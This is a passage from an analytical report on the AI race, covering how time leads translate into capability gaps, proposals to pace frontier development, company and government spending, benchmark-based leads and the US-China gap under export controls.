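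Time therefore helps followers only if copying outweighs reinforcement. Reinforcement should grow stronger relative to copying as AI does more of the research and companies share fewer of their results.

### When a few months decide

A lead of a few months is worth more when progress is fast, as Gan's model illustrates. It measures capability on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. At full speed, the first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. By his equations, a follower six months behind would trail by 0.1 when the leader was six months into the period, and by 0.7 when the leader finished. The units are arbitrary, but a constant gap in time becomes a much larger gap in capability as progress accelerates. If the same progress took ten years at a steady pace, a follower six months behind would never trail by more than 0.05.

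Forethought's three types of intelligence explosion differ in how long each round of improvement takes. When AI systems find a better algorithm, the developer can run it on chips it already owns, so a round could take weeks or less. A better chip design helps only after a factory has made the chips, which takes months. Expanding chip production means building factories, machinery and power plants, so a round may take years, at least until robots can do the construction. In six months, a developer might complete many rounds of software improvement but would not finish its first new factory.

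In a software explosion, the leader could be too far ahead to catch before its rivals, or its own government, understood what was happening. An explosion in chip production would give others years to copy the software, build their own factories or cut off supplies. In that case, the software lead would matter less than energy, manufacturing skill and construction speed.

Forethought expects a late intelligence explosion to depend more on industrial capacity, because if software alone were enough, the explosion would probably have come early. But the missing piece might be a single idea that is found late. By then the world would have far more chips than today, and whoever found the idea could apply it to all the chips they controlled. A late explosion could then be driven by software and be faster than any possible in 2027, in which case a lead of a few months would decide the outcome.

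### Pausing on purpose

A deliberate pause postpones the arrival of advanced AI, and its effect on the lead depends on who stops. Calls for a pause multiplied in 2026. In the Pacing the Frontier letter, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter, according to Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement*. In September, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He wants independent evaluators inside every frontier company, then limits agreed among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with other governments.

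A company that slows down alone mostly loses its place to its rivals, though a brief stop makes little difference. By Gan's formula for the commercial prize, a company level with two rivals would see its chance fall from 33% to 32% if it finished a month later than planned. Halving its research share would delay it by only four months, since its compute keeps growing, and would reduce its chance to 27%. If it cut research as far as the common limit would require while its rivals carried on, it would finish about four years after them and have roughly a 1% chance of the prize. Gan estimates that the probability of catastrophe would then fall from 75% to 57%, a much smaller drop than if all three slowed, because the other two would ease off only slightly.

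Companies that slow down together can keep their order, which benefits the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race he wants to slow. A rival could reasonably suspect that a freeze would protect Anthropic's position, even if he is right about the risks. The effect on a lead also depends on the type of limit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as one option, that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This rule would weaken the feedback loop in which a leader uses its newest model to extend its lead.

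The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would catch up. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump has opposed slowing on these grounds, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much of China's progress comes from copying them.

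Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out why. The follower advances through its own research, at a speed *a*, and through copying, which closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap each month. Once the leader stops, there is less left to copy every month, and the follower's slower research has to do the rest. It draws level after

ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months,

where *G* is the gap at the moment the leader stops. A six-month lead becomes twelve months of catching up if copying accounts for about 80% of the follower's progress at that moment. But Gan calculated that percentage from the AI Futures Project's estimates, so his result shows only that they are consistent with each other. If China relies less on copying, it will catch up sooner.

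ChinaTalk also thinks the objection is overstated. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. Limits on American compute would use up some of the lead, but probably not all of it. If American companies kept developing models but released them six months later, China would lose about six months of material to learn from, and the true gap might widen. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state, so by racing ahead they could hand China their best systems almost immediately. If they slowed down while improving security, they might also end up with a larger lead at the level that matters.

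Slowing down also preserves a lead for longer than stopping. In Gan's model, an American industry that put just under 1% of its compute into capability research would finish after 47 months instead of 18, and the follower would catch up only at the end. If the industry stopped completely, the follower would catch up in 12 months. This result depends heavily on the follower's research being slow. The model assumes it runs at 13% of the leader's full speed when both have reached the same capability, but nobody has measured the real figure for China.

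The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as hoping for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, provided China does not overtake. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by itself. If so, the second year would require either an agreement with China or making American models harder to copy. Amodei also favours making models harder to copy, along with tighter limits on chip exports.

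A pause by all countries would keep the gap in capability fixed, and the AI Futures Project thinks such a pause could last for years or even decades. But the lead measured in time would shrink if both sides kept adding compute, because a follower that secretly resumed work could close the same gap faster. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. A pause can hold only if each side would notice cheating soon enough to respond. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic similarly made any pause conditional on the leading laboratories taking part and being able to credibly show that they have slowed.

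In Gan's model, the leader can still finish first if the follower cheats on a pause. If the follower broke a three-year pause on its first day and the leader did nothing until the pause expired, the follower would overtake the leader's frozen models. The leader would still reach the end of the takeoff period first because its research is so much faster. The follower would benefit only if it could use its temporary advantage before then.

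The compute that accumulates during a pause also makes the takeoff faster once the pause ends. In the same example, compute doubles every six months throughout the three years, and the leader completes the takeoff period 3.6 months after restarting, compared with 18 months without a pause. A lead of two or three months, which would have mattered little in a slow takeoff, could then decide the race. The AI Futures Project worries that, with so much compute stockpiled, the collapse of an agreement could set off a very fast takeoff. Its *AI 2040* plan therefore includes a threat by each side to destroy the other's compute.

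## What companies, universities and states can spend on AI

The race models take each developer's resources as given. In late 2026, a handful of American companies spend far more on AI than anyone else, and universities rarely train notable models on their own any more. If advanced AI arrives in 2027, this distribution of resources will have had little time to change. It is much less likely to last until 2035, because spending can't keep growing at its present rate for that long.

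### Resources in late 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spend the most. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their capital spending, which pays for long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The total was more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and the four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Only part of this pays for training their own models. Much of the rest goes towards serving customers, some of whom are rivals.

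Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, while compute and infrastructure alone cost $7.33 billion. In the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, revenue reached $16.3 billion and compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion. Most of the company's $80.7 billion net loss for those six months is an accounting charge. Some investors hold notes that they can swap for shares, and when Anthropic's valuation rises, the extra value of those notes counts as a loss. The operating loss, the amount by which the cost of running the business exceeded revenue, was $693 million.

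Anthropic also raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. Its IPO and accompanying private share sales brought in more than $107 billion in November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

OpenAI is still private, so its figures are less reliable. Your AI Reference (2026), a small news site, reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites a source who put OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $50 billion in October, but Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September.

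A developer can rent the machines it uses. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to the Colossus and Colossus II computing clusters, according to the investment firm InterCapital. SpaceX also develops the Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's. It raised $85.7 billion in its IPO in June, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*.

A newcomer now needs much more money than one did five years ago. Anthropic's founders started in 2021 with hundreds of millions of dollars. Matching what the company spent on compute in 2025 would take more than $7 billion a year.

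The contrast between countries is just as large. According to Quartz's summary of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure leaves out government guidance funds, which have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000, less than the four American companies now spend in one quarter. The Apollo programme shows how much a determined government can spend. At its peak it took about 0.8% of US output, and Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, calculate that the same share would be about $244 billion a year today.

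| Builder or funder | Measure | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Planned capital spending | $220 billion | 2026 | Fitzgerald |
| Google | Planned capital spending | $195–205 billion | 2026 | Fitzgerald |
| Microsoft | Planned capital spending | $170 billion | 2026 | Fitzgerald |
| Meta | Planned capital spending | $135–145 billion | 2026 | Fitzgerald |
| OpenAI | Private funding | $122 billion | March 2026 | Your AI Reference |
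| OpenAI | Annualised revenue | $50 billion (disputed) | October 2026 | The Paypers |
| Anthropic | Revenue | $33.2 billion | January–September 2026 | Israel National News |
| Anthropic | Compute and infrastructure costs | About $14 billion | January–September 2026 | Israel National News |
| Anthropic | IPO and private share sales | $107 billion | November 2026 | WGCU |
| SpaceX | IPO | $85.7 billion | June 2026 | Israel National News |
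| Universities | Notable models made without a company | 1 of 95 | 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| Chinese guidance funds | Investment in AI firms | $184 billion | Since 2000 | Quartz |
| US government | A programme with Apollo's peak share of output | $244 billion a year | Hypothetical | Berg and Ho |

### How universities lost the frontier

Epoch AI keeps a database of notable AI models, meaning those that improved on the state of the art, were historically significant or were widely cited. Industry's share of them has grown steadily for a decade. Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* puts it at about 60% in 2023, and Stanford HAI puts it at 91.6% in 2025. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models that year by themselves and five with universities, while universities made one without a company.

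In a count of notable models, a cheap model with an influential idea counts as much as an enormous one. That is why Stanford and Tsinghua universities each produced 26 notable models between 2014 and 2025, twice as many as Anthropic. Yet universities have lost ground even on this measure, which doesn't require frontier amounts of compute.

Cost is the obvious explanation, since a single frontier training run may soon cost $1 billion. Secrecy probably contributes too. In 2020, developers released the training code for notable models about as often as they withheld it. In 2025, they withheld it for 80 of 95 notable models and made it open source for only four, so outside groups now have to work out much more for themselves.

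Small groups can still do impressive work. Olmo 3.1 Think, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. But the institute was matching a capability that already existed, and only on some tests.

As time passes, more developers will be able to train models with as much compute as earlier frontier models. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to use more than 10²⁶ training operations. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. By 2035 a group of universities might well be able to afford to train one, but they would be contenders to build transformative AI only if it needed no more compute than a 2025 model.

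### How long spending can keep growing

The four largest spenders plan to spend about 77% more in 2026 than they did in 2025. The table shows their spending if it kept growing at that rate from $730 billion, the midpoint of their 2026 plans, and compares it with US output (about $30.5 trillion in 2025, calculated from Berg and Ho's percentages). The last column shows the cash the four companies' businesses would generate if that cash kept growing by 24% a year, as it did in the first nine months of 2026.

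| Year | Capital spending at 77% growth | As a share of 2025 US output | Operating cash at 24% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | 2.4% | $0.66 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.29 trillion | 4.2% | $0.82 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.29 trillion | 7.5% | $1.02 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.05 trillion | 13% | $1.27 trillion |
| 2030 | $7.17 trillion | 23% | $1.57 trillion |

If spending keeps growing at this rate, four companies would spend more on data centres and equipment in 2030 than the US federal government now spends in total, which is about $7 trillion a year. By 2034 they would spend more than the entire US economy now produces in a year. The economy won't grow nearly fast enough to support this unless AI speeds growth up enormously, in which case transformative AI would already have arrived.

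Money will be a constraint well before 2034. According to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on the Turkish finance site hisse.net, the four companies' businesses generated $498 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, and capital spending used up $496.7 billion of it. A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. Fitzgerald's count of the 2026 spending is slightly higher, at over $515 billion. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have already stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

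From now on, spending can outgrow operating cash only if the companies borrow, sell shares or run down their reserves. On the table's assumptions, the shortfall from 2027 to 2029 totals $4.5 trillion. By comparison, the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The same article gives a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow covers. Lenders could probably finance that gap. Spending at that level would also mean that its growth had slowed to 59% at most.

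Electricity may be harder to get than money. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts in 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continued, and chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year, as Berg and Ho assume, demand for power would grow about 2.4-fold a year and reach roughly 900 gigawatts in 2029. Power stations larger than three gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build, so most of those needed for 2029 would already have to be under construction.

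Chips are also in short supply. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the leading AI processors, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe shortages of both processors and the memory chips used with them. When factories are working at capacity, extra money mostly raises prices, so spending can keep rising for a while without buying much more compute. Microsoft has reduced its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

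Growth of 77% a year will therefore very likely end before 2030. An arrival in 2027 would come during the boom or just as it ended, and arrivals in 2035 or 2045 would come long after it, when the machines of 2026 would hardly matter. Berg and Ho write off the value of AI hardware over four years, so a company would have to replace this year's chips at least twice to compete in 2035. In the middle and late cases, the ability to keep paying for new machines year after year would matter most, and that depends more on revenue or taxes than on how much investors were willing to spend during the boom.

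Progress would probably also slow. The compute used in frontier training runs now grows tenfold about every 17 months. If budgets stopped growing and only chips improved, a tenfold increase would take nearly six years. If advanced AI hadn't arrived by the end of the boom, it would then be less likely to arrive in any given year. The organisations that gained on the leaders would be those that could still increase their budgets when the leaders could not. These might include a Chinese industry with a small base of private investment, or a government that had so far spent little.

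### If investors lose confidence

Spending could also fall instead of levelling off. Investors' opinion of AI companies changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. By the end of the month they had lowered that to $1.4–1.5 trillion, and after technology shares dropped sharply on 5 November they were discussing $1.2–1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers. Anthropic still sold its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, but share prices often fall after large IPOs. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites an analysis by the financial firm Truist of 32 of the biggest IPOs, in which more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year.

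If a company's share price falls, it keeps the money it has already raised but has to give new investors a larger stake when it next raises money. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic could raise another $107 billion by giving new investors about 7% of the company. If its valuation fell by 90%, to $150 billion, it would have to give them 42% to raise the same sum.

Anthropic may well need to raise more money, because it has promised to buy far more compute than it can pay for today. Business Standard reports obligations of $518 billion in the coming years. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, in The Indian Express, cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion in agreements over a decade, some of them conditional. That would average about $80 billion a year, while revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. The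 company can therefore honour all of these agreements only if it keeps growing.

A company in this position could survive but stop being a frontier developer. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending goes on things other than serving paying customers. Serving those customers therefore cost at most $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, when they paid $16.3 billion. If it could no longer raise outside money, Anthropic could cut research and live off revenue from its existing models, at least until competitors' better models drew its customers away. It would still owe money for capacity it had reserved, and it warned in the prospectus that it might be left with leased infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs.

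OpenAI seems to be more exposed. In November 2025 it was planning for a loss of $47 billion in 2028 and did not expect to break even until 2030, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. Those plans are a year old, however, and such forecasts can go out of date quickly. The same article gives Anthropic's revenue forecast for 2026 as $15.2 billion, which the company passed in the first six months.

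Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would be much safer in a crash, because their other businesses would continue to make money and they could restore their finances simply by building fewer data centres. A crash would therefore favour Google DeepMind among today's leading AI developers, because it has a profitable parent company.

The same few companies would be the most likely buyers of what the failed developers left behind. They already own many of the machines and rent them out. Either side can end the Colossus contract with 90 days' notice, so if Anthropic stopped paying, SpaceX could soon be training Grok on the whole cluster. Suppliers also own shares in their customers. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC took part in Anthropic's $26 billion private placement. Their investment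 gives them a reason to rescue the company or take it over. But many of them also depend on AI spending, and a bad enough crash might leave the chipmakers unable to rescue anyone.

Newcomers could also benefit from a crash, since experienced researchers would be looking for work and used chips would be cheap. But newcomers would still need a patient backer when most investors had just lost money on AI. A large company or a government seems better placed to take advantage of a crash than a start-up.

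The leaders may well avoid all of this, because customers increasingly pay for their growth. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, 55% in the first half of 2026 and about 30% in the third quarter of 2026. It made its first operating profit, nearly $1 billion, between April and June 2026. The Indian Express reports that the same group of customers was spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. A company growing like this can buy more compute without investors' approval. If the growth continues, the wait until 2035 will entrench today's leaders.

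But the revenue is very new. Nearly a quarter of it came from two customers in 2025, and many of the largest clients have no long-term contract, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. Revenue growth also slowed from about 150% between the first and second quarters of 2026 to 47% between the second and third. Anthropic's history is another reason to doubt that money secures a lead, since it overtook much richer companies within five years of its founding. Revenue is stronger evidence that today's leaders will still exist in 2035 than that they will still be ahead.

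### Could a government outspend the companies?

Berg and Ho asked how large a training run the United States could carry out if it treated AI like the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. They imagined a project started by the government that pools private companies' AI resources and takes a similar share of national output to those earlier projects at their peak. They estimate what would be physically possible and do not predict that it will happen.

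Their calculation starts from $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% of it spent on hardware. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar of its price, and they assume that each year's money buys 30% more computing power than the last. The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, and less precise arithmetic doubles it. The total is

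0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

As a check, they projected how much AI hardware Nvidia would sell in the United States anyway and assumed the government pooled most of it. This would be equivalent to 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, around 500 times the compute used for Grok 3, the largest run at the time. On existing trends, developers would have reached that scale about two years later.

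Power did not seem to be an obstacle. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but companies were already planning to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first.

Berg and Ho make several generous assumptions. They take political support for granted and leave out the price rises that such a large buyer would cause. Very large training runs also require preparatory experiments, which take time regardless of funding. Perhaps the most awkward problem is that a war over Taiwan might both create the political will for such a project and cut off its chip supply.

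Private spending has overtaken the budget imagined in July 2025 for an Apollo-sized AI programme. The four largest companies plan to spend three times as much in 2026 as such a programme would. To match them, the government would have to spend about 2.4% of national output every year. The 27 million H100 equivalents imagined for the programme are no longer extraordinary either. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, and at its recent growth rate it would pass 27 million in less than five months.

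The government's main advantage over companies is its legal power to combine the chips they have already bought, since no company can put most of the country's chips to work on one model. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, even if the government added no money of its own, and would bring progress forward by about a year.

If advanced AI arrives by the end of 2027, pooling is the only way a government could get ahead. Berg and Ho's project needed three years of purchases, so one that began in 2027 would not have all its hardware until the end of 2029. A 2035 arrival would leave enough time to build, but whether the government could outspend the companies would depend on how the boom had ended. If private spending had levelled off at $1 trillion a year or more, outspending the industry would take over 3% of current output, around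 four times Apollo's peak share. If private spending had collapsed, $244 billion a year might exceed what all the companies were spending together, and chips and researchers would be cheap, but it would be hard to persuade taxpayers to fund a technology that had just disappointed investors.

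## How far ahead the leaders are

Amazon has the largest capital budget for 2026 but has never had the leading AI model, so spending is only a rough guide to who is ahead. Test scores are a more direct measure. Since 2024, three American companies have taken turns having the top-scoring model, usually for weeks at a time, while the best Chinese developers have been about half a year behind.

### Turning scores into months

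Researchers measure a lead in time by finding when the leader first reached the follower's score. The scores often come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one number. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2, which scores 152.72. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to exceed that score, reaching 153.43 on 18 November 2025, 210 days earlier, so Z.ai was seven months behind. Comparing June's scores gives a similar lag. The leading model that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.29, or 8.57 points more than GLM-5.2, and the leaders need just over seven months to gain that much at 14 points a year.

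The measured lead depends on what counts as matching a score, and even more on the choice of index. When Epoch AI compares countries, it treats models within one point of each other as equal. By that rule, GLM-5.2 had caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, and the first American model clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December, so the lead was six months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis and puts GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind.

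Outsiders can usually test only the models that companies release. If one company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and its rival releases immediately, that company's measured lead is three months too short. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The error could be largest, and matter most, once a company has automated its own research, because it would have good reasons to keep that system to itself.

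Developers can also train their models to do well on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones whose questions developers haven't seen. It concludes that the public benchmarks understate the gap between freely downloadable models and the best closed ones by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models on outside hosting services to protect their data, and a poor service can lower a model's score.

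### Who has held first place

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, and no model since has led for 100. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead up to June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. It counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

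Many of the 17 models that led during those 28 months replaced an earlier one from the same company. From June 2024 to June 2026, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held first place in Epoch AI's scores, and the lead passed between them five times. OpenAI took it from Anthropic in September 2024, lost it to Google in March 2025 and regained it in April, then lost it to Google again in November and regained it in December. This count is sensitive to revisions in the scores. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, Google also led for two weeks in February and March, but in the June edition the same Google model scores 1.6 points lower and never leads.

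All three companies were already building large language models when GPT-4 came out. In the random-gap model, when leads are as short as theirs, today's order poorly predicts the order in 2035, but only among companies already close to the front. Evidence that time helps newcomers would have to come from outsiders reaching the front.

For each of nine developers, the table shows how many months have passed since a leading model first reached the score of that developer's highest-scoring model. The scores come from Epoch AI's data as of mid-June 2026.

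| Developer | Best model | Release | Score | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 1.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 | 0.5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 | 4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 | 6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.4 | 5 |
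| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.7 | At least 8.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 148.9 | At least 8 |

Three of the nine, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were founded in 2023. Of these, xAI came closest to the leaders. In July 2025 its Grok 4 matched the score OpenAI's o3 had reached less than three months earlier. Epoch AI's speculative estimates suggest that Grok 4 took about eight times as much training compute as GPT-5, which beat it a month later. So a newcomer could get close to the leaders within about two years, but apparently needed a very large amount of compute. By April 2026 xAI had fallen behind several Chinese developers, although its model in the table was a beta version.

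Meta dropped out of the leading group and came back. Llama 4 Scout, one of the models it released in April 2025, scored about the same as Anthropic's best model from the previous June. Meta then set up a new laboratory, and a year later its model Muse Spark was four months behind the leaders, a recovery few organisations could afford.

There has been more turnover in China. From November 2025 to May 2026, the highest-scoring Chinese model came in turn from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba. Baichuan, which made the first Chinese model in Epoch AI's comparison in 2023, was no longer competing for the lead. Z.ai also has close ties to Tsinghua University, which Epoch AI lists as a co-developer of its GLM-4.6. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American leaders with a changing group of dozens of Chinese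 developers. If he is right, it is easier to predict that a Chinese company will be a contender in 2035 than which one it will be.

Outsiders have joined the group behind the leaders, which is some evidence that time helps newcomers catch up. None has taken first place, so there is no evidence so far that time also helps them overtake the leaders.

### How quickly others can download the same capability

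Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them, while the leading American ones are closed. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

For each day of the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. It resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This test is lenient towards open-weight models, and the delay grows to six months if their scores have to be strictly higher. The average gap of 8 points between the leading and open-weight models also suggests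 a longer delay, since the leading score takes nearly seven months to rise that far.

A July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reports that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The delay had been six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. It also cautions that open-weight models may not repeat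 the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

A later test showed that a model only a few months behind the leaders can be much less capable. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which appeared in July 2026. The testers gave it 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, in which the attacker can run any code, while the most capable closed models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not have got the same results from them.

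It is unclear whether the gap is still shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months on cyber tasks and a September estimate of about seven months on a visual test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

A newcomer can start from an open-weight model perhaps half a year behind the best models. To overtake the leaders, the newcomer would still need the compute and skill to improve that model faster than the leaders improve theirs.

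### The gap between the United States and China

Every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and was four months at its narrowest. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which was more than eight months old. Qwen3.7-Max reduced the gap to about five months in May 2026, by Epoch AI's one-point rule.

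Estimates from the second half of 2026 are a little higher. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the gap at six and a half months. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. According to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts it at about 3% in October. A small percentage can still mean a long delay. GLM-5.2 scored only 5% lower than GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index but was seven months behind.

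### Chips and export controls

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that an advantage of that size in training compute would produce a 13-month lead if Chinese companies could not copy American models. Copying cuts that lead by about half. The delay formula for budgets also gives 13 months if *g* × *e*, the factor by which a follower's disadvantage shrinks each year, is about 13.

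Despite US export controls, Chinese companies have kept using American chips, partly by renting them in other countries. Heffernan mentions accusations that Moonshot trained on restricted chips in places such as Thailand. The Chinese embassy called the accusations unfounded. According to Ahmed, tighter rules on rented compute were making it harder to use American chips by November 2026. Z.ai faced delays, and DeepSeek was moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

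The move to Huawei supports the argument that controls become less effective over time. Purchases of domestic chips help pay for better ones, and Chinese companies also learn to do more with less computing power. The German broadcaster DW reports that the restrictions led them to concentrate on open models built with "good enough" technology. In AISI's comparison, on tasks that both models could solve reliably, DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at list prices and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A developer short of chips can run many more copies of a model like DeepSeek's, although list prices are an imperfect measure of the computing it needs.

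The gap in training compute seems to be widening. DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3 in December 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, and about 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's training compute thus grew a little over twofold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier training runs. Alibaba probably trained Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, with less compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-4 in 2023.

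Chinese companies aren't closing the gap through spending. Heffernan, whose article compiles other sources, cites estimates of 2026 capital spending of $764 billion by the largest American cloud companies, growing about 76%, and $102 billion by their Chinese counterparts, growing about 80%. If both rates continued, which is unlikely, Chinese spending would take about 90 years to catch up.

The capability gap can shrink while the compute gap grows, because each extra month of lead requires several times more compute than it would if the lead grew in proportion to compute. With *g* × *e* at 13, tripling the American compute advantage would add only about five months to the lead, and China could cancel that gain by getting better at copying. But China can't get ahead by copying, and a compute shortage does the most harm to the frontier research that could put it ahead.

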